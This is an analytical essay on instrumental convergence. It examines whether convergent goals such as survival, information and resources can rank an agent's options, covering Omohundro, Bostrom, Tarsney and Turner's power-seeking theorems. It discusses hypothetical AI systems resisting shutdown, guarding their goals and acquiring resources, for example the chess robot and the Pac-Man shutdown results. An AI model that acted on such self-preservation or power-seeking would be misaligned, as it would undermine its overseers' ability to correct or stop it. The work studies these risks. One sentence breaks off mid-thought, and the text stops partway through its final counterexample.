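# Whether Convergent Instrumental Goals Can Rank All of an Agent's Options

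## Convergent goals and what it would mean to rank options by them

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to use many of the same means. Staying alive, gathering resources and learning more would help an agent trying to cure malaria as well as one trying to fill warehouses with paperclips. If this is right, someone who doesn't know an agent's final goals can still make some guesses about what it will do. Researchers who worry about advanced AI have relied on such guesses since at least 2008, because they doubt that anyone can be sure beforehand what final goals a very capable system will have.

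Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the subject, describes a highly capable player at the start of an enormously complicated game, who must choose once between gathering more resources later and never gathering any more. An observer who doesn't know the player's goal can still easily guess that the player will choose to gather more. If the player must instead choose between a truckload of iron and a truckload of carbon, the goal of gathering resources doesn't help the observer guess, because both trucks carry resources. A paperclip maker would take the iron and a diamond maker would take the carbon, but the observer doesn't know whether the player is one of these or something else entirely.

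The truck example is typical. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow showed that whenever two acts in a one-off decision have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible sets of desires make the first more rational and infinitely many others favour the second. Even the guess that an agent will want resources has exceptions, such as an agent whose only desire is to own nothing. The observer therefore has to work with probabilities, estimating what share of the goals the agent might have would favour each option. For some pairs of options, one is clearly more likely to be favoured. A complete ranking would compare every pair of options an agent could ever face in this way and put them all in a single order. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) proved that no such ranking exists if the observer makes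 only minimal assumptions about the agent's goals. The significance of this result depends a good deal on what he means by an option, a ranking and minimal assumptions.

### Final goals and the means they share

A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues as a means to something else. As Arbital points out, most people on aeroplanes bought a ticket because they wanted to get somewhere, not because they enjoy buying tickets. Likewise, an agent needs no separate urge to pursue a convergent instrumental goal. It only has to notice that doing so serves its final goals.

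The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. He made the case with a chess-playing robot in a conference talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009). The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so it will try to prevent shutdown, which is a very bad outcome by its own standards. It also has reason to rewrite its own software, because a better algorithm would help it win for the rest of its existence. But it has to do this carefully, because a mistake that changed its goal would harm its chess for just as long. It will also want space, time, free energy and matter, since more of these would help with almost any goal, including chess.

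Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, kept the idea but avoided the word "drive", which suggested to him a psychological tug of the kind people feel. People have no drive to fill out tax returns, for example, although filing taxes is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for people today. His instrumental convergence thesis is that attaining any of several instrumental values would make an agent's goal more likely to be achieved "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He named five: self-preservation, goal-content integrity (keeping one's final goals from changing), cognitive enhancement, technological perfection and resource acquisition.

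Bostrom noted exceptions to these goals, where an observer relying on the list alone would guess wrong. A software agent that can easily copy itself may not care much whether any particular copy survives. An agent may rewrite its own final goals, for instance to make a promise believable to others, or because part of its utility function takes up more storage than it is worth. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence. And an agent that arrives after rivals have secured everything within reach may have nothing left to acquire.

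According to Bostrom, if you know what goal the designers meant to install and trust that they succeeded, you can predict the agent's behavior from that goal. If somebody made the agent by copying a human brain, you can predict its behavior, with caution, from the human's. If you know neither of these things, you have to reason from convergent means, which Bostrom expected to reveal only that the agent would pursue the instrumental values in question. Its particular actions might still surprise everyone. For example, an observer could correctly predict that an agent will acquire more energy without knowing how it will do so.

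A list of five goals is a poor basis for ranking options because it doesn't include the goals' relative weights. If one option brings more computing power and another brings more safety, the list doesn't settle which is better. It would help if all five goals were forms of one thing, such as power. Neither Omohundro nor Bostrom made much of the concept of power, but many later authors have, including Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021 and Joseph Carlsmith in 2022. Tarsney explains why it is natural to group the goals this way. An agent has at least some power to pursue its goals while it is alive and none once it is dead, and resources, information and a better mind all add to that power.

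The argument then depends on what "power" means. A definition is useful for prediction only if it doesn't depend on what the agent wants. If power means the ability to pursue your ends effectively and at no cost, then of course it is useful, but Gallow objects that this is true in the way that cost-free birthday candles are useful, and that an observer who doesn't know the agent's ends won't know what power looks like for that agent. Tarsney proposes that power is the ability to influence the probabilities of outcomes, and that an agent has more of it when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions. He uses decision trees to make "a wider range" precise.

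### Decision trees, lotteries and expected utility

A decision tree represents everything that could happen from a given point on. At some nodes the agent chooses which branch to follow, and at others the branch is random, with fixed probabilities. Every path ends in a final outcome. Tarsney considers all finite trees whose final outcomes belong to a fixed, finite set of at least three outcomes.

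In one small example, there are three possible outcomes: the world fills up with paperclips, it fills up with diamonds, or a certain button stays pressed forever. The agent first chooses whether to go left or right. If it goes left, it gets paperclips or diamonds with equal probability. If it goes right, it then chooses between taking paperclips for certain and pulling a lever, which gives an 80% chance of the button staying pressed and a 20% chance of diamonds.

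A strategy specifies an action for each choice node in the tree, or a probability of taking each action if the agent randomizes. The strategy determines how likely each final outcome is, and decision theorists call that probability distribution a lottery. Going left leaves one lottery available, while going right leaves two basic ones and every mixture of them. For example, an agent that goes right and tosses its own coin to decide whether to pull the lever ends up with paperclips half the time, diamonds a tenth of the time and the button two-fifths of the time.

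For an agent that maximizes expected utility, the shape of the tree beyond the fork matters only through the set of lotteries each option leaves available. The agent's utility function gives each outcome a number (between 0 and 1, say), and the expected utility of a lottery is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probabilities. The value of an option is the expected utility of the best lottery it leaves available. For example, one agent might give diamonds 1, the button 0.5 and paperclips 0, while a second gives diamonds 1, paperclips 0.6 and the button 0.

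| Lottery | Paperclips | Diamonds | Button | Expected utility, first agent | Expected utility, second agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Right, take the paperclips | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Right, pull the lever | 0 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The first agent goes right, because the lever is worth 0.6 to it and the coin only 0.5. The second goes left, because it values the coin at 0.8 and the lever at 0.6. We can ignore mixtures here, since the expected utility of a mixture always lies between those of its components. Both agents like diamonds best. They choose differently at the fork because they rank the other two outcomes differently, so an observer who knew only each agent's favourite outcome couldn't have told them apart.

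All this assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, which Tarsney calls a substantive assumption. It concerns how the agent reasons from ends to means, and is compatible with any ranking of outcomes, however bizarre. The usual argument for it is that agents who violate it can be exploited, and Omohundro gave a version of this argument in his talk. Suppose you prefer being in Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. You will drive in circles, wasting time and energy without ever being better off by your own standards, and other people can exploit the pattern. Omohundro claimed that any agent that doesn't behave like an expected utility maximizer is open to some loss of this kind, and that a self-improving AI would want to remove all such weaknesses if doing so didn't take too many resources.

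Tarsney is sceptical of arguments like this one, though he cites recent critics and doesn't go into the dispute himself. Bostrom had already given one reason for doubt when he discussed the related argument that a clever bookmaker can drain the money of anyone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability. An agent that doesn't expect to meet such a bookmaker, or that has a policy of never betting, loses little by being somewhat incoherent and saves the effort of correcting it. The Memphis driver is certainly in trouble, but that example only supports avoiding circular preferences, which is much weaker than maximizing expected utility. It is therefore safest to read Tarsney's results as applying to expected utility maximizers, and to treat how closely actual systems resemble them as a separate question.

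### The agent's ranking and the observer's

The Memphis driver lacks a ranking in the proper sense, because his preferences aren't transitive. A ranking is transitive if, whenever A stands at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, A stands at least as high as C. It is complete if it compares every pair of options, with one above the other or the two level, and partial if it leaves some pairs without any comparison. By a complete ranking, then, I^mean

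## Options that offer everything another option offers

Sometimes one option leaves an agent every lottery that another option would, plus some others. An observer can then rank the first option above the second without knowing what the agent wants, because the agent could still do exactly what it would have done under the second. Tarsney treats this relation, inclusion, as the simplest sense in which one position gives an agent more power than another. Predictions based on inclusion are very safe, but very few real choices are between options related in this way.

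The predictions concern what Tarsney calls a random agent, an expected utility maximizer whose utilities are drawn at random from some probability distribution. The distribution is unknown to the observer but must meet three conditions. First, swapping utilities between outcomes never changes how likely a utility function is. Second, the distribution excludes no region of utility functions. With three outcomes, for example, each utility function is a point in a cube, and every part of the cube that has any volume gets some probability. Third, the probability that the agent is indifferent between all outcomes is zero. When two options tie, the random agent picks either with equal probability.

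A ranking is weakly convergent if, under every distribution that meets these conditions, a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two options as the lower-ranked one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose the higher-ranked option, and absolutely convergent if the agent always chooses it with probability 1.

### Inclusion

With three outcomes, every lottery is a point in a triangle whose corners are labelled paperclips, diamonds and button. Each corner represents getting that outcome for certain, and the centre represents equal chances of all three. An option is a region of the triangle. The region has no dents, because the agent can mix any two strategies by tossing a coin, and it includes its edges.

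An agent can choose between two rooms. In the small room it can take paperclips for certain or pull the lever from the earlier example, which gives an 80% chance of the button staying pressed and a 20% chance of diamonds. The patch for this room is the line between the points for those two choices. The large room has the same two choices plus a second lever that gives diamonds for certain. Its patch is a triangle with that line as one side, so the large room includes the small one.

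An agent that likes diamonds best strictly prefers the large room. An agent that likes paperclips or the button best is indifferent, since it would never touch the second lever. Each outcome is equally likely to be a random agent's favourite. Leaving aside agents with joint favourites, a third of agents therefore prefer the large room, and the rest choose either room with equal probability. A random agent thus chooses the large room with probability 2/3.

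Tarsney's Proposition 1 generalizes this. Inclusion is weakly convergent, and strictly convergent whenever the higher-ranked option offers at least one lottery that the other does not.

1. No agent strictly prefers the smaller option. Whatever lottery it likes best there, the larger option offers the same one.
2. Some possible agent strictly prefers the larger option. Pick a lottery that only the larger option offers. Because the smaller patch has no dents, we can draw a straight line with the picked point on one side and the whole patch on the other. Each utility function gives a direction across the triangle in which expected utility rises. Choose one that rises straight across the line towards the picked point, and it puts that point above everything in the smaller patch.
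3. Many similar agents agree. If the agent in step 2 values the picked lottery by some margin more than anything in the smaller option, then changing each of its utilities by less than half the margin can't reverse its preference. For example, an agent with utility 1 for diamonds and 0 for everything else gets 1 in the large room and at most 0.2 in the small one, a margin of 0.8. So any agent that values diamonds above 0.6 and the other outcomes below 0.4 also prefers the large room. These utility functions fill a region with some volume, which must have some probability.
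4. All the remaining agents are indifferent and split evenly. Adding the agents from step 3 takes the larger option's share above half.

Inclusion isn't absolutely convergent, because an agent that only wants paperclips may toss its coin and walk into the small room. The proposition doesn't determine how far above a half the probability is. The conditions allow distributions in which most agents have two joint favourites, and under those distributions, the probability in the example falls from two-thirds towards a half.

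### Interior inclusion

Ties keep Proposition 1 from giving certainty. Tarsney's second relation rules them out by requiring all of one option's lotteries to lie in the interior of the other's. A point is in the interior of a patch if the patch extends at least a little way beyond it in every direction. The small room does not meet this requirement because its line is an edge of the large room's triangle.

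Suppose instead that the agent chooses between two budgets. With the small budget it can raise any one outcome to a 40% chance, leaving the other two at 30% each. With the large budget it can raise any one outcome to 60%, leaving the others at 20% each. Each budget's patch is a triangle, and the smaller triangle sits inside the larger without touching its sides. An agent that values diamonds at 1, the button at 0.5 and paperclips at 0 can get an expected value of 0.55 from the small budget and 0.7 from the large one. An agent that values diamonds at 1, paperclips at 0.6 and the button at 0 can get 0.58 and 0.72. Any agent's gain from having the large budget instead of the small one is a tenth of the sum of two differences in value, one between its favourite outcome and its second choice, and the other between its favourite and its last choice. The gain is zero only if the agent values all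 three outcomes equally.

According to Proposition 2, interior inclusion is absolutely convergent. The proof starts with the lottery in the smaller option that the agent likes best. This lottery lies in the interior of the larger option, so it gives every outcome some chance, and the larger option also offers every lottery close to it. Unless the agent is totally indifferent, it prefers some outcome to another. Moving a little probability from the worse outcome to the better one produces a lottery that the agent prefers to anything in the smaller option, and if the move is small enough, the larger option offers this lottery. Total indifference has probability zero, so the random agent chooses the larger option with probability 1.

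### Survival, information and resources

Tarsney uses these two relations to recover several of the convergent goals that Omohundro and Bostrom listed. Survival is the easiest to recover. A destroyed agent can't influence anything, so its death leaves a single lottery, which is one point in the triangle. If the agent could get that lottery by staying alive and doing nothing, then survival includes death. Usually the point also lies in the interior of what the living agent can bring about, so any agent with preferences strictly prefers to survive. If the point lies on the edge, an agent may not strictly prefer survival. For instance, if the world would certainly fill up with paperclips without the agent, an agent that wants only paperclips gains nothing by surviving.

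The idealization is that a living agent can bring about exactly what would have happened after its death. An idle machine that is still running may not be able to do this, because it uses electricity and people may behave differently if they know it could become active again.

The argument about information is closely related to a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967, which says that an expected utility maximizer never expects to do worse by making a free observation before it chooses. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) shows that Frank Ramsey had already reached this idea in an unpublished note and that Hosiasson had given a similar argument in 1931. Schwarz gives a short version of the proof in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*. An agent that chooses now picks the single act that does best on average over everything it might have learned,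 while an agent that learns first can pick the best act for each thing it might learn. The maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima, so learning first is at least as good.

In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow illustrate the theorem with an even-money bet of one dollar on a horse. You can listen to a free tip before deciding whether to bet. Suppose the tipster is equally likely to forecast a win or a loss, and you would give the horse a 70% chance of winning if the tipster forecasts a win and a 30% chance if the tipster forecasts a loss. Without the tip, betting and not betting are both worth nothing on average. If you listen and bet only when the tipster forecasts a win, you expect to gain 40 cents in half the cases, or 20 cents overall.

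| Policy | Win $1 | Lose $1 | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never bet | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Always bet | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Bet only if the tipster forecasts a win | 35% | 15% | 50% |
| Bet only if the tipster forecasts a loss | 15% | 35% | 50% |

The first two lotteries were available without the tip and still are, because you can ignore it. The other two are new, and the last would suit somebody who wanted to lose money. Tarsney treats free information as a case of inclusion because an agent can always take the same action whatever it learns, so learning never removes a lottery. Free information is often a case of only plain inclusion. For example, someone who mainly wants to avoid any change in their money will never bet, with or without the tip.

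The idealization is that the information costs nothing. Ahmed and Salow exclude costs in money, time and opportunity, and add that the observation must not affect the events on which the agent's success depends. An example from Schwarz shows how easily the idealization can fail. You are choosing between a crime novel and a biography, and you can first read a plot summary that reveals the villain. The summary would take the suspense out of the novel, so you would rather choose without reading it. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes the usual answer, which is that such exceptions involve a hidden cost of learning. That fits the inclusion argument well, since reading the summary removes the outcome of reading the novel in suspense, which was available before.

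Another of Ahmed and Salow's examples is harder to explain as a hidden drawback. An unmarked clock has one hand that can point in any of 60 directions, and you can judge its position only to within one place. You may buy a bet that the number is odd, or a bet that it is even, at 60 cents each for a prize of a dollar. Without looking, you would buy neither. If you look when the hand is at 53, your evidence leaves 52, 53 and 54, two of which are even, so you buy the losing bet. You would buy the losing bet wherever the hand pointed, and you can work this out beforehand. The example assumes that you can have evidence without being able to tell exactly what it is, which philosophers dispute. Tarsney's trees rule this out, because an agent in a decision tree always knows which branch it is on. The trees also assume precise utilities, and Bradley and Steele (2016) showed in *Can free evidence be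 bad?* that Good's theorem can fail for agents with imprecise beliefs or desires.

Resources are the least certain of the three cases. Acquiring more money, energy or computing power would satisfy interior inclusion if it made an agent better at achieving every end, as the large budget does in the example above. But hardly any resource helps with every end. Money might help an agent make paperclips or diamonds but not keep a button pressed. The agent's patch would then grow towards two corners and not the third, and an agent that cared only about the button would be indifferent to having the money. If the money also attracted thieves who might damage the button, even plain inclusion would fail. Tarsney calls the connection with resources "a bit more tenuous" than the others.

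### Older rankings built on agreement

One option includes another exactly when no expected utility maximizer, whatever its goals, would strictly prefer the other. Step 2 of the first proof shows that if an option offers even one lottery that another lacks, some expected utility maximizer would strictly prefer it. Statisticians and economists have long used partial rankings based on this kind of unanimity, and the best known is David Blackwell's ordering of experiments.

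An experiment here is any source of signals about the state of the world, defined by how likely each signal is in each state. One experiment is more informative than another if every agent, in every decision problem, expects to do at least as well with it. *Weighted Garbling* (2024) traces this definition to work by Bohnenblust and colleagues in 1949. Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that it is equivalent to a condition that doesn't mention agents or decisions. The less informative experiment must be a garbling of the other, which means that you could reproduce its signals by adding noise to the other's signals without looking at the state.

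*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), a set of lecture notes, gives an example with two possible states and a test that identifies the true one three times in four. If you run the test twice, both results are right with probability 9/16, both are wrong with probability 1/16, and they disagree with probability 6/16. If you forget the second result, you have exactly the information a single test would give. So a single test is a garbling of two tests, and nobody expects to do better with one than with two.

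In many pairs of experiments, neither offers everything the other offers. Suppose a patient has malaria, typhoid or dengue, each with probability one third. One blood test shows for certain whether the patient has malaria, and another does the same for typhoid. A doctor who only has to decide whether to treat for malaria is right every time with the malaria test. With the typhoid test she is right two times in three, which is no better than always assuming the patient doesn't have malaria. The figures are reversed for a doctor who only has to decide whether to treat for typhoid.

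Each doctor strictly prefers a different test, and *Lower Bounds for Prior Independent Algorithms* (2021) points out that such a disagreement means neither test is a garbling of the other. The two tests are unranked rather than tied. Slightly improving one test would break a tie, but if the malaria test also caught one typhoid case in a hundred, the typhoid doctor would still want the typhoid test. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026) explains that the same problem arises when one experiment is better at telling some states apart and worse at telling others apart, because some decision might depend on the states it confuses.

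*Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) attributes the large number of unranked pairs to the strong requirement that every agent agree. Requiring agreement from fewer agents can rank more pairs. In 1988, the statistician Erich Lehmann did this by considering only decisions in which states and actions both have an order and higher actions are more valuable in higher states. One example is deciding how much fuel to store for a winter of unknown severity. *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (2024) explains that Lehmann's ordering ranks more pairs than Blackwell's because it requires agreement only on these decisions, not on all possible ones.

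One lottery over amounts of money first-order stochastically dominates another if, for every amount, it is at least as likely to pay that much or more, and for some amount it is more likely to. Every agent that prefers more money to less will choose the dominant lottery, though agents without that preference might not. For example, an even chance of $10 or $20 dominates an even chance of $10 or $15. But dominance doesn't rank $12 for certain against an even chance of nothing or $30, since a cautious agent might take the $12 and a bold agent the gamble.

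Tarsney's observer can't assume that agents prefer more money, or more of anything else. If agents can have any goals, they will never all agree on how to rank two options that each lead to a single lottery, unless the lotteries are the same. Inclusion avoids this problem because it compares sets of lotteries. Even an agent with unusual goals finds the larger set at least as good, because it can still choose any lottery from the smaller one.

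### Gallow's objection that this is trivial

Even if an agent wouldn't object to having more choices without giving anything up, Gallow's remark about birthday candles is meant to show how little follows from this. Free candles would be useful, but that doesn't mean we should expect robots to collect them. He distinguishes the claim that something would be useful to have from the claim that it is rational to pursue it, and argues that only the second lets us predict how an agent will behave. He says that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he might fail and because he cares less about the wealth than about the time it would take to get it. He also doubts that having more options is always useful, since a longer list takes more effort to choose from and can make other people resentful.

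Tarsney replies that the notion of power in Gallow's example depends on the agent's ends, whereas inclusion doesn't. You can check whether one patch lies inside another without knowing anything about the agent. He grants that both proofs are elementary but thinks the results matter for two reasons. First, an agent that strictly prefers the larger option may sacrifice something or take some risk to get it. Second, the two propositions cover survival, information and perhaps resources at once, where earlier authors had argued for each separately.

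This seems a good answer to the charge that the definition makes the result trivial. It also addresses the difference between having power and pursuing it. In Tarsney's framework, an option is an action together with everything it leaves open, so it already accounts for what an agent gives up by pursuing power, and the propositions are about what the agent will do. But those sacrifices can stop the propositions from applying. Someone who spends twenty years making a billion dollars can't spend those years on something else, so trying to become a billionaire rules out some outcomes and doesn't offer everything the alternative does.

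### Why real choices rarely satisfy inclusion

Tarsney accepts that most choices, perhaps all, close off some possibilities to open others, so a real agent will rarely if ever face two options where one offers everything the other does. He thinks the results may still be useful as approximations. Good's theorem is informative even though information is almost never completely free, and economists learn from models of infinitely repeated games even though no real game goes on forever.

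Whether the approximation works depends on which relation we start from. Interior inclusion still holds after small losses. Suppose overheads use up a little of the large budget, so the agent can raise its favourite outcome only to 59%, leaving the others at 20.5% each. The smaller triangle still lies wholly inside the larger one, so the prediction doesn't change.

Plain inclusion is much more fragile. Suppose the walk to the large room takes a little longer, which creates a 1% chance that the paperclips there will have turned into diamonds by the time the agent arrives. Only the small room now offers paperclips for certain, so neither room includes the other. The third of agents who like diamonds best still prefer the large room. But the agents who would have taken the paperclips, who used to be indifferent between the rooms, now strictly prefer the small one. They make up slightly more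 than a third of all agents, because some who like the button best would rather have paperclips than risk pulling the lever. If each utility is independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, about 37% of agents prefer the small room, 33% prefer the large one and 30% are indifferent. The probability that a random agent chooses the large room falls from 67% to 48%. A one-in-a-million chance of losing the paperclips would have the same effect, because any loss is enough to decide the choice for an agent that was indifferent.

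Whether one option can include another also depends on how finely we describe outcomes. Gallow distinguishes "small world" decisions, in which some outcome could follow from either of two acts, from "grand world" decisions, in which the outcomes specify which act the agent chose. He thinks real agents face grand world decisions. An agent that wants to calculate the digits of pi might prefer not to take time away from its calculations, and we shouldn't rule out that preference by leaving the act out of the description. But if every outcome specifies the act that led to it, two options never share an outcome, so neither can include the other.

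Tarsney briefly considers agents that care about their own actions. He concludes that no goal would be absolutely convergent for them, since any agent might dislike a particular action strongly enough to avoid it. He thinks weak and strict convergence might still hold, because an observer who knows nothing about the agent has no reason to think it more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it. But inclusion can't support that argument, which requires comparing options that lead to entirely different outcomes.

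## Comparing options by how many outcomes they reach, whichever they are

Suppose one option lets an agent choose between paperclips and diamonds, while another leads to the button staying pressed whatever the agent does. Inclusion doesn't rank these options, because they have no lottery in common. But a random agent has a two-in-three chance of taking the first option (again ignoring ties for favourite), because each of the three outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite and the first option offers two of them.

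This guess relies on relabelling. If we swapped the words "paperclips" and "button", the second option would lead to paperclips for certain, which the first option also offers. Tarsney argues that an observer who doesn't know an agent's goals should measure its power without regard to which outcomes it can bring about. One option would then rank at least as high as another if it offered at least all the other's lotteries, with the outcomes renamed. But some relabellings change the odds, and the rankings also depend on how the observer divides the world into outcomes.

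### Visit distributions and copies

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; conference version 2021) uses relabelling to work out which actions are best for most goals. Its agents face Markov decision processes rather than decision trees. Each process has a finite set of states, and the agent's action in each state fixes the probabilities of the next one. A reward function gives every state a number, which the agent collects each time it visits that state. The process never ends, and later rewards count for less. If the discount rate is 1/2, for example, a reward counts half as much for every step the agent has to wait for it.

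These agents choose between visit distributions instead of lotteries. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state, and its visit distribution lists how often it takes the agent to each state, with later visits discounted like later rewards. The policy's value is the sum of each state's reward multiplied by its discounted visits. A state's set of visit distributions therefore plays the same role as an option's set of lotteries.

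The paper's running example has two rooms and a shutdown state. From the starting state the agent can go left, go right or shut down. Shutdown is permanent, and an agent that enters a room can't leave it. Each room has an entrance, a lower state and an upper state. In the right room the agent can stay in either the lower or the upper state for as long as it likes. In the left room it can stay in the lower state, but after each visit to the upper state it must go back down. With a discount rate of 1/2, an agent that is now in the lower state of either room has these policies to choose from:

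| Room | Policy | Discounted visits to lower state | Discounted visits to upper state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Stay | 2 | 0 |
| Left | Alternate | 4/3 | 2/3 |
| Right | Stay | 2 | 0 |
| Right | Alternate | 4/3 | 2/3 |
| Right | Go up and stay there | 1 | 1 |

If we swap the two lower states with each other and the two upper states with each other, everything available on the left becomes something available on the right. Turner and colleagues therefore say that the right-hand set contains a copy of the left-hand set. They require the relabelling to be an involution, which means that it only swaps pairs of states. Shutdown has a single visit distribution, with two discounted visits to the shutdown state. Swapping that state with a lower state turns this distribution into the one for staying in the lower state, so each room also contains a copy of shutdown.

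### Counting permutations of a reward function

To find out what copies imply about agents with unknown goals, Turner and colleagues take any reward function and list every way of permuting its rewards among the states. They call this list the reward function's orbit. Suppose that what the agent can do after one action contains a copy of what it can do after a second, and that it can reach the states involved only by taking one of these two actions. Then the first action is better under at least as many reward functions in the orbit as the second is, whatever the discount rate and the original reward function. They prove a matching result for POWER, their numerical measure of how much value an agent could obtain from a state on average.

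The proof pairs each reward function that makes going left better than going right with the one produced by swapping the rewards between the rooms.

1. Going right is now worth at least as much as going left was before. The right room contains a copy of the left room, and that copy now has the left room's old rewards.
2. Going left was worth more than going right before the swap, by assumption.
3. Going right before the swap was worth at least as much as going left is now. The left room now has the rewards that its copy in the right room used to have.

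Together, these steps mean that going right is better than going left after the swap. Different reward functions stay different after the swap, so each one that makes left better has its own counterpart that makes right better. The third step needs the relabelling to be an involution, meaning that applying it twice restores the original labels. If it instead moved the left room's rewards to the right room, the right room's to a third place, and the third place's to the left room, the left room wouldn't end up with the rewards that its copy used to have.

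In a small case, we can count how many reward assignments favor each option. Suppose a very patient agent cares only about its long-run average reward, so the starting state and the entrances don't matter to it. The other five states have rewards of 5, 4, 2, 1 and 0 in some order, which gives 120 possible orders.

| Where the highest rewards are | Best move | Number of orders |
|---|---|---|
| 5 in either right-hand state | Right | 48 |
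| 5 in the left lower state | Left | 24 |
| 5 in the shutdown state | Shut down | 24 |
| 5 in the left upper state, 4 in the left lower state | Left | 6 |
| 5 in the left upper state, 4 in either right-hand state | Right | 12 |
| 5 in the left upper state, 4 in the shutdown state | Shut down | 6 |

The last three rows differ because an agent can't stay in the left upper state. If that state has the 5 and the state below it has a 2, the best long-run average in the left room is 3.5, so the agent prefers a 4 elsewhere. In total, going right is best in 60 orders, going left in 30 and shutting down in 30.

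The word "most" in the paper's name for this relation includes ties. If we change the top reward from 5 to 10, the left upper state becomes worth visiting every other step, and left and right are each best in 48 orders, with shutdown best in the remaining 24. Right still ranks at least as high as left, but an observer who gave every order the same probability would think the agent equally likely to enter either room.

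For patient agents, Turner and colleagues prove a result that applies to many more environments, because it compares only where agents can end up, not how they get there. Most permutations of any reward function make it best not to stay forever in any given state. An agent may still pass through that state, as a robot may cross the middle of a room without staying there. But an agent can't pass through shutdown, so avoiding a permanent stay there means avoiding shutdown altogether. In the video game Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost goes to a single "game over" state, while a player who escapes can still reach thousands of long-run patterns. Most reward functions therefore favour escaping, even though most of them have nothing to do with the game's score.

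The theorem requires an exact copy. If the right room had a slightly slippery floor, so that an agent trying to stay in the lower state sometimes slid into the upper one, the visit distributions would no longer match. The authors acknowledge that such irregular randomness makes their conditions hard to meet, and hope future work will cover options that are only almost similar. They also warn that their results compare only one pair of options at a time. Right may rank above left for most members of an orbit, and left may rank above shutdown for most members, without both being true for most members.

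### When one option contains several copies of another

A bare majority is a weak basis for prediction. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) improve on it in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They simplify Pac-Man to three outcomes: the player dies, eats a cherry or eats an apple. Suppose the utilities of these outcomes are 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death is best in two of the six possible orders. Swapping the utilities of death and the cherry in those two gives two orders that favour survival, and swapping those of death and the apple instead gives two more, for a total of four.

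Suppose an option contains *n* copies of another, and each of the *n* swaps leaves the other copies where they are. Then at least *n* times as many permutations favour the option with the copies as favour the other, so the option with the copies is at least as good in *n*/(*n* + 1) or more of all permutations. This result settled the earlier paper's conjecture that an action leading to 500 times as many options would be better for at least 500 times as many reward functions. In the example of the two rooms, a patient agent that goes right can stay forever in either of two states, so the right room contains two copies of shutdown. The theorem therefore requires a ratio of at least two to one, which is exactly the ratio of the counts, 60 and 30.

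The same ratios apply to many agents that don't maximize utility. Turner and Tadepalli prove this for agents that choose at random but favour better outcomes, for agents that accept anything above a threshold, and even for agents that minimize utility. In the Pac-Man example, a minimizer survives in four of the six orders, just as a maximizer does. An agent that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 survives for certain in two of the orders and has an even chance in the other four.

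This means that the observer doesn't need to know how well the agent reasons, but also that the result depends almost entirely on the number of outcomes. The paper's main example is another video game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player explores a temple full of traps. Far more screens are possible after 1,000 steps if the player has left the first room than if it has stayed. If an agent maximizes the reward of the final screen, most ways of distributing rewards among those screens favour leaving. The example is less convincing to anyone who thinks many of those screens are much the same.

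Orbits contain no probabilities, but if the observer thinks every permutation of a utility function is equally likely, the share of an orbit that favours an option is the probability that an agent from that orbit will favour it. This assumption is Tarsney's first condition on random agents. His two remaining rankings extend the idea of copies to decision trees.

### Permuted inclusion and permuted interiority

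Under permuted inclusion, option A ranks at least as high as option B if some relabelling of the outcomes turns every lottery in B into a lottery in A. A ranks strictly higher if it also contains other lotteries. Permuted interiority requires the relabelled lotteries to lie in the interior of A.

According to Proposition 3, permuted inclusion is weakly convergent but not strictly convergent. Tarsney shows why it isn't strictly convergent using a choice between going up and going down. Going up gives outcomes one, two and three with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between two lotteries, with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, or 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping the first two outcomes turns the upper lottery into the first of the lower ones, so going down ranks strictly higher. But since the third outcome has the same probability in every lottery, an agent that prefers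 outcome one to outcome two goes up, and an agent with the opposite preference goes down. The two preferences are equally likely. The extra lottery benefits only agents who would have gone down anyway, so it doesn't make a random agent more likely to go down.

Proposition 4 is that permuted interiority is strictly but not absolutely convergent. This would be valuable because it would give a definite prediction for many pairs of options that share no outcome. However, neither Proposition 3 nor Proposition 4 is true as stated in the June 2025 text.

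### Why rotating three outcomes breaks the proof

The following counterexample is a fresh check, not a published result. Lottery A gives paperclips a 50% chance, diamonds 30% and the button 20%. Lottery B gives paperclips 20%, diamonds 50% and the button 30%. B moves A's paperclip chance to diamonds, its diamond chance to the button, and its button chance to paperclips. Each lottery is therefore a relabelling of the other, so permuted inclusion ranks them equally. If Proposition 3 were correct, a random agent would be equally likely to choose either one under every admissible distribution.

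Suppose that one of the three outcomes, picked at random, is worth 1 to the agent and the other two are worth nothing. Now suppose instead that one outcome is worth nothing and the other two are worth 1.

| Outcome that stands out | Expected utility of A and B if it is worth 1 and the rest 0 | Expected utility of A and B if it is worth 0 and the rest 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | A 0.5, B 0.2 | A 0.5, B 0.8 |
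| Diamonds | A 0.3, B 0.5 | A 0.7, B 0.5 |
| Button | A 0.2, B 0.3 | A 0.8, B 0.7 |

If the agent has a single good outcome, it prefers B with probability 2/3. If it has a single bad outcome, it prefers A with probability 2/3.

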